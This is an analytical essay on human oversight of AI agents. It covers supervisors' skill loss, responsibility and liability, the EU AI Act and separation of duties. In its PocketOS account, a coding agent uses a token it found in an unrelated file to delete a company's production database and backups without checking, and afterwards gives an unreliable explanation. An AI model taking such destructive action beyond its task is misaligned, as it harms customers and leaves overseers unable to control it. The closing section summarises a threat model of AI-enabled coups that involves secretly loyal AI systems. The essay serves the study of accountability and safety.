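Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of it. The company describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by using it. A security engineer recalled that Claude once made a proposal that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

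Some employees also felt they were learning less about their systems. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and gradually learns how the system works. Claude often goes straight to the fault, so the engineer doesn't read that code. Employees asked one another fewer questions too. One said 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half reported no change in how their teams worked together.

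Some engineers deliberately solved problems without Claude to keep their skills. Others didn't mind losing skills they no longer used, or expected to recover them if necessary. The survey recorded these opinions but did not test anyone's skills. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond.

### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

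In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the work of overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. Agents produce more than people can follow, so people approve work without examining it closely. They then get less practice at weighing evidence, and their approvals become less careful. If developers train new agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful oversight even rarer.

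The evidence for these steps is uneven. Studies of coding agents, including Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, show that supervisors take shortcuts. The claim that their skills then decline rests mostly on analogy with older automation, medicine and chatbots. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured the brain activity of people writing essays with ChatGPT, a task quite different from supervising an agent. The training loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues themselves call "potential".

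The claim also fails to distinguish overseeing work from no longer doing it. A founder who reads an agent's code carefully still practises reading code. The loss of skill may come mainly from careless oversight, which would fit the higher scores of the students who reviewed each file.

Mitchell and colleagues propose building "strategic friction" into tools, for example by having people record their own decision before they see the agent's, or asking them what evidence would change their mind before they approve a risky step. They also propose that employers rotate people between doing a task with AI and without it, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the underlying work unaided. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or else practise on a simulator, though a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

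People may not welcome these remedies. The agent users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment recognised that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. The remedies also take time. Suppose each of the three founders spends two of their ten weekly checking hours doing some of the agents' work by hand. Together they can then check 96 pieces a week instead of 120. If this practice keeps their detection rate at 80%, they catch more errors overall only if the rate would have dropped below 64% without it.

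Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This explains why adapting may be hard, but it doesn't show that people are failing to adapt. The Norwegian doctors did not get measurably worse.

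Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that people rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. They also argue against expecting better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now.

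### When only one person knows the system

Knowledge of a particular system is especially fragile in a small team. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) notes that no one person has ever had to understand all of a piece of software, but the team together has to understand enough to change it safely. The paper calls the erosion of this shared understanding cognitive debt. A team may not notice the debt for a long time. Software engineers in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describe gaps that surface when somebody has to change or explain the code.

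Suppose that each founder is the only one who understands one of the booking company's three systems, and that each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that the company loses its only expert on at least one system is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If two founders understand each system, the company loses all knowledge of a system only if at least two founders leave, and the chance of that is about 3%. This assumes that founders leave independently, which may not be true if they fall out with each other.

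When a founder leaves, the remaining founders have to check code they have never seen. If Oertel and colleagues' estimates applied, they would find fewer than half as many errors per hour as someone who had written it with AI. A larger company might have a junior employee who learned the system by fixing small faults in it. The booking company has no such employee, and even large employers such as Anthropic now hire proportionally fewer juniors.

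A company can also lack this knowledge without anyone leaving. If an agent builds a system and a founder approves it without ever studying it, nobody at the company has ever understood it. Agents make it easier to catch up, and 42% of the surveyed Anthropic staff used Claude every day to understand existing code. An agent can explain what a departed founder's code does, but not why the founder wrote it that way if nobody recorded the reasons.

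### The comparison with compilers

Perhaps the skills people are losing will stop mattering. Early programmers wrote instructions close to the machine's own. Compilers now generate such instructions from more readable programming languages, and most programmers rarely inspect the result. Some Anthropic employees compared the move to AI with this earlier change. One noted that with the switch to compilers, most engineers lost a deep understanding of how programs handle memory.

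The comparison holds for some skills. A founder doesn't need to remember the exact form of a command that an agent can supply. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an AI query or a web search can easily correct syntax errors.

The comparison with compilers is weaker for judging what the software should do. A programming language has defined rules, so a compiler receives precise instructions. A founder who asks an agent to let diners cancel late has not specified how late or who pays, so the agent has to choose, and somebody needs to be able to recognise a bad choice. Programmers who use a compiler also stay in practice because they still write and read the source code that expresses their decisions, while a founder who reads only an agent's summaries doesn't get that practice.

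The comparison with compilers fails for knowledge of a particular system. Many programs depend on the same few compilers, so a small number of specialists can maintain them for everybody, and many users report faults. Only three people have much reason to understand the booking company's code, and if they stop understanding it, no specialist elsewhere will have kept track of it.

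## Who is responsible when delegated work goes wrong

Being "responsible" for a failure can mean causing it, deserving blame for it, having to answer for it, or having to pay for the harm. A founder who no longer understands the company's code, for example, still has to answer to customers when it fails, but may or may not deserve blame. Because the word has several meanings, two people can agree on every fact about an agent's mistake and still disagree about who was responsible.

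### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the fullest account the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

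The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an API token (a key that lets a program send commands) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production data, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so one command destroyed both in nine seconds.

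The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports on Railway's blog that PocketOS has all its data back.

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

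An act or omission causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The agent's command caused the deletion, but so did the token's presence in a file the agent could read and the lack of a delay before Railway carried out the command. The location of the backups made the damage far worse.

Someone deserves blame if they could and should have acted differently. This usually requires control, meaning they could have prevented the harm, and knowledge, meaning they knew about the danger or ought to have known. An AI agent can cause harm, but few people would say it deserves blame in this sense.

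Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone or face a penalty, and it doesn't always require fault. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake. Companies have tried to avoid liability by blaming their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument.

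A person or company is accountable when they must explain their conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Whether or not he could have foreseen the deletion, Crane was accountable to the rental firms, which could stop paying. Railway was accountable to its customers. It publicly explained what had happened and changed its software.

### What each company controlled and knew

Four organisations contributed to the PocketOS deletion. The table sets out the two conditions of blame for each.

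| Organisation | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (the user) | Which agent to use, what files it could read, where to keep other backups | Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
| Cursor (the tool maker) | The agent's built-in instructions and any limits on its commands | Its agent had ignored an instruction to stop in an earlier incident |
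| Anthropic (the model developer) | How it trained the model | Models can break instructions, but it had no obvious way to know what PocketOS's token could do |
| Railway (the host) | What tokens could do, whether deletion was immediate, where volume backups were stored | A command sent through its API deleted a volume at once |

Crane says that PocketOS created the token to add and remove website domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway gave no warning of this and offered no way to limit a token to one kind of task, although customers had asked for one for years. If this is right, PocketOS controlled the token without knowing what it could do. It could more easily have discovered the problem with the backups, since the documentation included a warning about them, though Crane complains that it was buried.

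The evidence about Railway's knowledge is stronger, because much of it comes from the company. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway as saying that customers could undo deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. An engineering post by Abdelwahab describes how Railway delays deletions. Railway had therefore recognised that customers might delete a volume by mistake, and had protected those who did so through the dashboard. Abdelwahab says that the agent bypassed the protections by using a "legacy endpoint", an older route for sending commands. Railway's chief executive seems not to have known that this route was unprotected, because he replied publicly to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

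Crane says less about his own company. He calls the incident a failure by Cursor and Railway and of the backup design, and puts off the question of the model. He had contacted lawyers, so he had reason to be careful. He does not explain whether the agent needed approval to run commands or whether anyone was watching it, and both affect how much control PocketOS had given up. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* is more critical of the "poorly supervised" agent, but treats it as only one cause of the disaster.

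Crane also relies on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because agents' explanations of their own steps are often wrong. One rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so that rule may not have covered what the agent did. The confession also makes it easy for readers to blame the agent, which cannot pay compensation or lose a customer.

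### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He preferred to ask what each person had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He did not want to blame whoever was in charge, because that person may have had little control over what happened, or the organisation as a whole, because that would hold no individual responsible.

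*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the same problem in how companies build and use agents, where control and knowledge are spread among so many organisations that none has a complete view of the risk. PocketOS knew which data was essential to its customers but didn't know what the token could do. Railway could have found that out, but it could not have known that PocketOS had left the token where an agent would find it.

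In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so neither may have the control that blame requires. This can leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

The PocketOS incident is a better example of many hands than of a responsibility gap. Several people could have predicted that an agent might misuse a powerful key, even if probably nobody could have predicted that it would respond to a mismatched credential by deleting a volume. They could have taken ordinary precautions, such as delaying deletions or keeping a backup somewhere else. A responsibility gap would be easier to argue for if each company had taken reasonable precautions and the agent had got past all of them.

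Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four responsibility gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot explain to others what they did with the system and why.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain a decision to the public or to the bodies that supervise them.
- **Active responsibility:** people are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to carry it out.

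The division is useful because the gaps have different remedies. A complete log of the agent's commands would have helped Crane explain the deletion to the rental firms, but not prevent it. The gap in active responsibility contributed more to the damage. As far as the accounts show, nobody at PocketOS was responsible for finding out what its tokens could do, and nobody at Railway had made sure that every method of deletion included the delay.

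### The moral crumple zone

Too much blame can also fall on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, lost control. Many people blamed the pilots, although automation had contributed to both the emergency and their lack of practice.

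Crane only partly fits this description. His customers saw him as the person closest to the failure, and he could not have stopped the nine-second deletion once it began. But he ran the company that chose the agent and decided what to store where, so he had more control than an operator who takes over a system somebody else designed.

An employee who approves an agent's work is a clearer case. Suppose the booking company hires someone to approve 400 of its support agent's replies in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds to read each customer's message, look up the booking and check the reply. If the agent promises a refund that the company doesn't owe, the log will show that this employee approved it, but not that the founders had set a workload that made careful reading impossible.

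### Whether small teams make responsibility clearer

Small teams might seem to avoid the problem of many hands. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A smaller team involves fewer people in each piece of work.
2. When fewer people are involved, it is clear who is responsible.
3. People who are clearly responsible take more care.

Therefore a small team that delegates to agents should take more care than a large one.

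The first premise is true inside the company but may be false for the work as a whole. PocketOS was small, yet four organisations contributed to the deletion. A larger company might have had its own database administrator, who would have worked near the developers and known where the backups were. A small company rents that expertise from a host it may know only through its website. As teams shrink, some of the people involved in the work are employed by suppliers instead, and a founder can't see or direct them.

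The second premise conflates accountability with blame. If a company has one founder, accountability is clear because customers know whom to call, but the founder may not have had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

Suppose a founder runs 50 agents, each producing 20 pieces of work a week, and 5% of the pieces contain an error. If each check takes 15 minutes, the founder can check 40 of the 1,000 pieces in ten hours. If they detect 80% of the errors in those pieces, they will catch an average of 1.6 of the 50 errors and miss about 48. Even if they detected every error in the pieces they checked, they would catch an average of only two.

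The founder meets both conditions on paper, with the ability to open any of the 1,000 pieces, stop any of the fifty agents, and read any log. After a failure, a customer can truthfully say, "You could have checked this." That is true of each error separately, but the founder could not have checked everything. Investigators who start from the one error that caused harm will tend to overestimate how much control the founder had, because they overlook the 959 other pieces that went unread that week.

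The third premise has mixed support. Holding people accountable for accuracy made students check an automated aid more carefully, but had no significant effect on professional pilots. A founder who cares more about errors might also read more carefully, but would still have time to read only a small share of the work.

A small company may also cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a company with $100,000 in assets has a 10% chance each year of causing its customers $1 million in losses, and a $20,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $50,000 in harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the company can't pay out more than its $100,000, so the precaution reduces its own expected payments by only $5,000. A larger company that could pay the full $1 million would have a financial reason to buy the precaution, while the small one would buy it only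 out of conscience, to protect its reputation or because an insurer insisted.

The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a small team makes it easier to find someone who has to explain a failure. This helps customers who would otherwise be passed from department to department, but the person who explains the failure may not have been able to prevent it.

### Taking on more than one can check

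One reply is that the founder chose to run fifty agents. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame the driver for the earlier decision to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces blame back to a time when the person still had control. If the founder knew that nobody would read 96% of the agents' work and went ahead anyway, lacking control when something failed is a poor excuse.

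The reply is persuasive when applied to founders who ignore an obvious overload. They only have to judge whether the total load is reasonable, which is less demanding than checking everything. But delegating more than one can check is not always wrong. If the unread work consists of drafts that somebody will rewrite anyway, very little can go wrong. The founder deserves blame for leaving work unchecked when errors could do serious harm and nothing else limits that harm.

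PocketOS shows why the number of unread pieces of work can be a poor guide to responsibility. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the company had too many agents to supervise. A single agent deleted everything with a token it was able to reach. Blame might therefore be traced to a decision about access, and Crane says he didn't know how much access the token gave.

Founders can also rarely tell when they have taken on too much, since few teams measure how many errors they miss. Ignorance is a weaker excuse if they could easily have measured this, for example by rechecking a sample. Under tracing, two founders who took the same risk are also equally to blame even if only one of them was unlucky, though customers and courts will mostly hear about the unlucky one.

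The argument is weakest when someone else sets the workload. The founders chose to give the employee 400 replies to approve, and the employee may lose the job by refusing, so most of the blame belongs to the founders. The employee might still deserve some blame for approving replies without opening them and letting the founders believe they had been opened. If the employee tells the founders that 72 seconds per reply is too short, the founders can no longer claim they didn't know. A written warning is especially useful because it stays on record with the log of approvals.

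A founder who blames the load on competitors has a weaker excuse, even though a company that checks more carefully may lose business to one that doesn't. The founder keeps the profits if the risk works out, and the diners whose names might leak never agreed to it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal rules on human oversight, but the main ones do not apply yet. They cover only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education or the administration of justice, or as safety components in certain regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an AI agent is not necessarily high-risk. An agent that manages restaurant bookings or edits a car rental firm's software probably isn't, while one that screens job applicants probably is.

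The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use the systems in their work. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state.

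The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend use if it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

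Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't limit how much work one person may oversee. Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and a regulator could argue that "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and neither article specifies a detection rate or the share of work that someone has to check. Apart from requiring two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, the Act doesn't specify how many people a deployer needs. A company that appointed one trained person with full authority to oversee fifty agents could reasonably argue that it had complied.

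Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that providers must design oversight measures, but deployers don't clearly have to implement them. This may understate deployers' duty, because Article 26 requires them to follow the instructions for use and refers to their freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording seems to imply that deployers will implement the measures, though it leaves them a lot of room to implement them poorly.

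Their technical criticism is stronger. Article 14 assumes that a person can follow what a system is doing and stop it in a safe state. A nine-second deletion would be over before anyone could intervene. Rolling a system back also requires a safe state to return to, and at first the only one available to PocketOS was three months old.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies that supply the tools agents use often count as neither system providers nor model providers under the Act, so it reaches them mainly through contracts. If PocketOS's agent had been a high-risk system, Cursor would have had duties as its provider and PocketOS as its deployer, but Railway, which controlled whether the deletion could be undone, would probably have had none under these articles.

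Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

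The amendments also weakened a duty that does apply to ordinary systems. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. If the booking company operated in the EU in December 2026, this might be the only duty in the Act that concerned its founders' ability to oversee a coding agent.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

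Making these rules stricter might not help if people can't do what they require. Ben Green argued this in 2022 after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The evidence suggested that people could not reliably do the tasks the policies gave them, such as noticing when an algorithm was wrong. The policies could still make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because an official was nominally in charge. They also let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to the frontline staff who used the algorithm, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

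Article 14's provision on automation bias is open to the same objection. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but they can be aware of it and still fail to resist it. In Skitka's flight simulation, warnings reduced one kind of error but not the other.

Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review the case before the agency went ahead. This would move the burden of proof from the overseer, who now has to catch the errors, to the organisation that wants to use the system.

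A private company has no equivalent public review, but its customers could ask for similar evidence. A restaurant that buys the booking software could ask what share of the reservation agent's chats someone reads and what share of planted errors that person finds. The restaurant would learn much more from answers of 5% and 60% than from a statement that humans oversee the agent.

Oversight requirements can still be useful despite Green's argument. In the earlier example, the three founders catch about five of the 20 errors their agents make each week, which benefits customers. A legal requirement also gives an employee grounds to ask for more time or for the authority to stop an agent. Green's objection is strongest when a company uses an overseer's presence to justify running an agent it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

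### When agents outrun the person answerable for them

Legal scholars have begun to describe the mismatch between agents and their supervisors in terms of span of control. Blycha and colleagues argue that agents act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for them to supervise. They think this already strains accountability when one person oversees one agent, and that the problem becomes acute when one person is responsible for many. They call the wider problem a "legal attribution gap", meaning that technical records can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what authority it acted.

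Such a gap can exist even when someone is morally responsible. Courts may identify who was at fault, but slowly and only after the harm is done. If agents from several companies work together, reconstructing what each agent did may cost more than the loss.

They propose that the responsible person decide in advance what an agent may do. Software would then check each action against those decisions and refer unclear cases to the person. They compare this to an investor who sets prices for buying and selling shares. A later trade at those prices is fairly attributed to the investor, even if the investor was asleep at the time. Under this arrangement, one person could take responsibility for far more actions than they could watch.

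The comparison works when people know which risks to write rules about. An investor knows that prices matter, but PocketOS did not know that its token could delete a volume, so it had no obvious reason to write a rule against that. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the rules do not constrain anything they omit. The system is also their own proposal, and they list testing it among the open questions.

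The system would record who gave each approval, so that careless approvals could be traced. This improves accountability, but the records could also make it easier to blame people for failures they had little power to prevent, a problem known as the "moral crumple zone". The paper proposes limiting how many cases an agent may refer to a person, which would help if someone set a realistic limit. It also concedes that the system can't control how carefully people consider each case.

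Blycha and colleagues set a stricter standard for what a company should know about the risks of its agents than for how closely it must control them. In negligence law, a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. They argue that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible damage have made harm of that kind foreseeable. A company therefore can't excuse itself by saying its agent was unpredictable, because the unpredictability is part of the risk it knew about. The argument relies heavily on Australian and English cases, and courts elsewhere may decide differently.

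If courts accept this reasoning, the PocketOS deletion has made similar losses harder to excuse. Crane could say he had no idea what the token could do, but after such a widely reported case, a founder who loses a database the same way in 2027 would have to explain why nobody had checked.

The same reasoning could apply to suppliers. Blycha and colleagues cite an American case in which a court allowed a claim that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. They also describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, which alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. It is still an open question whether the law should go further and impose strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Strict liability would spare a rental firm from proving which of four companies had been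 careless. But if it fell only on the company that used the agent, a founder could have to pay for a deletion that the host could have prevented with a 48-hour delay.

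## Separation of duties and the power to refuse

Separation of duties means splitting an action among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. It is meant to stop any one person or agent from causing harm, whereas liability matters after the harm is done. PocketOS lacked this protection, so the agent could delete both the database and its backups with one token and without anybody's agreement.

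Separation of duties and second reading both put two people on the same piece of work, but they guard against different problems. A second reader looks for mistakes and can assume that the first reader wanted to get the work right. Separation of duties guards against misuse and concealment, so it has to work even when one person is trying to deceive the other. Any careful colleague can check an invoice for typing errors. But a founder who is stealing would ask the colleague who is easiest to fool, so the person who checks for theft has to be someone the founder can neither choose nor overrule.

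### The accounting and computing versions

Accountants traditionally separate three duties: authorising a payment, holding the money and recording what happened to it. An employee who both holds the money and keeps the books can pay a personal bill and record it as office supplies. If somebody else keeps the books, the employee can still take the money, but the accounts will show a payment that nobody authorised. Someone who can authorise payments but not make them can steal only with the help of an accomplice or a colleague who doesn't question the payment.

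*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a similar principle for computers, called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Its examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

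In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson adapted the accounting version of separation of duties for business software. They proposed that people change important data only through approved procedures, such as one that always records a payment in two places. The system would list who may run each procedure and on which data, and would divide the steps of a transaction among different people. They also barred anyone who creates or approves a procedure from running it on live data. Otherwise a programmer could write a payment procedure with a hidden flaw and then use the flaw to steal. This rule is the most relevant to AI agents, because the person who writes an agent's instructions is in effect writing the procedure.

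### Why small teams struggle with it

Separating three duties requires three people to be at work. Suppose each of the booking company's founders is available on 90% of days, independently of the others. If each founder has one fixed duty, all three are available on only 73% of days. On the other days, payments wait or somebody performs two of the duties.

A more flexible version lets people change roles from one payment to the next, as long as nobody fills two roles in the same payment. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, call this dynamic separation of duty. They describe a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but didn't satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. If each payment needs only the agreement of any two founders, they can make payments on 97% of days. A founder working alone can't separate duties under either version.

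The best current evidence on fraud in small organisations is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners covering 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a median loss of $126,000, slightly more than the $123,000 at organisations with 10,000 or more. A loss of that size could close a small company, while it might go unnoticed in a large company's results.

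| | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls in place** | | |
| Management review | 41% | 79% |
| External audit of the accounts | 51% | 91% |
| Hotline for reporting fraud | 24% | 85% |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 8% | 32% |
| **Share of cases involving** | | |
| False or inflated bills | 28% | 18% |
| Tampering with cheques or payments | 18% | 8% |

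The survey's 18 controls don't include separation of duties, so the evidence on it is indirect. Payment tampering, which separate duties should make harder, is more than twice as common in the smaller organisations' cases. Insurance Journal (2008), reporting on an earlier edition, noted that cheque tampering commonly occurs where one person controls every step of paying out cash. In the 2026 survey, investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of all cases, and somebody overriding the controls in another 19%.

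ACFE asked fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and included only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. This excludes frauds that nobody discovered and most that were too small to justify hiring an examiner, so the cases aren't a random sample and can't show how often small companies suffer fraud. The survey's smallest category also groups companies of three people with companies of 99.

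### What can take its place

According to international auditing standards, small companies often can't separate duties fully, but close oversight by an owner who also manages the business may compensate. According to the same standards, such an owner can also override the controls more easily. To provide that oversight, the owner might open the bank statements before the bookkeeper sees them, approve every new supplier, and pay an outside accountant to compare the books with the bank's records.

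The survey offers some support for these substitutes. The median loss was $84,000 where managers reviewed accounts and transactions, and $186,000 where they didn't. Surprise audits were associated with losses of $74,000 instead of $149,000, and with frauds that lasted eight months instead of 16. Median losses varied little with an organisation's size, so size alone probably doesn't explain these gaps. But organisations that review their accounts may be better run in other ways, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

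Compulsory holidays separate duties over time instead of between people, because whoever fills in for the absent employee sees the books. Organisations that required holidays or rotated jobs had about half the median loss of those that did neither. This is one of the cheaper options for a small team, provided somebody else knows how to do the work.

Owner review does not protect anyone from fraud by the owner. Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, but those frauds caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees, and typically lasted almost two years. Co-founders, investors and customers therefore need a check that the owner doesn't control, such as an outside accountant who gets statements directly from the bank.

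### One employee and three agents

AI agents seem to solve the staffing problem because a company can create as many separate roles as it likes. Suppose the booking company hires an employee to run its finances, and the employee sets up three agents. A purchasing agent turns invoices into payment requests. An approval agent checks that each request comes from a supplier on the approved list and falls within the budget, then releases the money. A bookkeeping agent records the payment and compares it with the bank statement.

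The arrangement works well against honest mistakes. If the purchasing agent reads $4,800 as $48,000, the approval agent will probably notice that the amount exceeds the budget. But the two agents may be prone to the same errors, in which case the approval agent could miss some of the purchasing agent's mistakes.

Now suppose the employee adds an invented hosting company to the approved list and sends in a monthly invoice for $7,500. The purchasing agent requests the payment, and the approval agent finds the supplier on the list and releases the money. The bookkeeping agent records a hosting cost that matches the bank statement. After a year the employee has taken $90,000, the median loss from billing schemes in ACFE's survey. No agent has made an error, and the log shows three parties agreeing to every payment.

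The log is misleading because one person controls all three agents. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for whatever a computer system grants permissions to, and treat it as the unit of accountability. If the agents all use the employee's login, the system has one principal. Separate logins would make the log clearer, but the employee could still change all three sets of instructions. Under Clark and Wilson's rule, someone who can write the approval agent's instructions shouldn't also be able to submit invoices to it.

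The founders can restore the separation by checking only payments to new suppliers or changed bank accounts. If three of the company's 60 monthly payments fall into this group and each check takes ten minutes, a founder spends half an hour a month, compared with ten hours for checking all 60. The employee must not be able to edit the approved list without the founder, and the founder should confirm that the supplier exists by some means other than the invoice. This wouldn't stop a real supplier from overcharging and sharing the proceeds with the employee. About half of the frauds in the survey involved more than one person, and 29% of the accomplices were suppliers.

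Agents can even reduce the time that separation of duties takes, if different people control them. One founder could configure the purchasing agent, another the approval agent and the third the bookkeeping agent, with none able to change the others' instructions. A founder who invented a supplier would then have to get the payment past rules that someone else wrote, and the founders would spend no time on ordinary payments. The weak point is that whoever administers the account on which all the agents run could quietly change any of them. In a small company, that person is often the most technical founder.

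### The AI Act's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires two people to check an AI's output in only one situation, when a company or public body uses AI for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Under Article 14, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are among the fields where a false match could do the most harm, but the rule doesn't apply to them where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

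The rule is easier for a small organisation to meet than it may sound. According to a passage from the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically in its logs.

The passage gives the consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for the rule, so the two people are mainly there to catch errors. But each can also refuse, since nothing may happen until both confirm. Two AI agents wouldn't satisfy the rule, because it requires natural persons. However, it doesn't require them to be independent of each other, so a manager could assign two subordinates who both expect trouble if they object.

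### Large undertakings and the people they need

Something like separation of duties also operates across whole societies, though nobody designed it. A leader who wants to do something seriously wrong usually needs many other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, object or report it. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin with the help of rebel troops and declared himself head of the German government. Senior officials wouldn't carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers held a general strike. The coup collapsed within a week.

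*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group or even one person could seize power without winning many supporters. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, or developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then rely on. A few people might also get exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them to plan, persuade or develop weapons.

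The argument depends partly on whether AI systems can replace the people whose cooperation matters. They can already do much of the work of a finance department or a support desk, but they can't yet keep military control of a city. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with more capable systems, including military robots. Small companies have already begun to replace these people. Suppose the booking company's founders decide to keep charging restaurants that have cancelled. A support employee answering the complaints might object, resign or tell a journalist. An AI support agent may just explain the charges, and might not know that the restaurants had cancelled.

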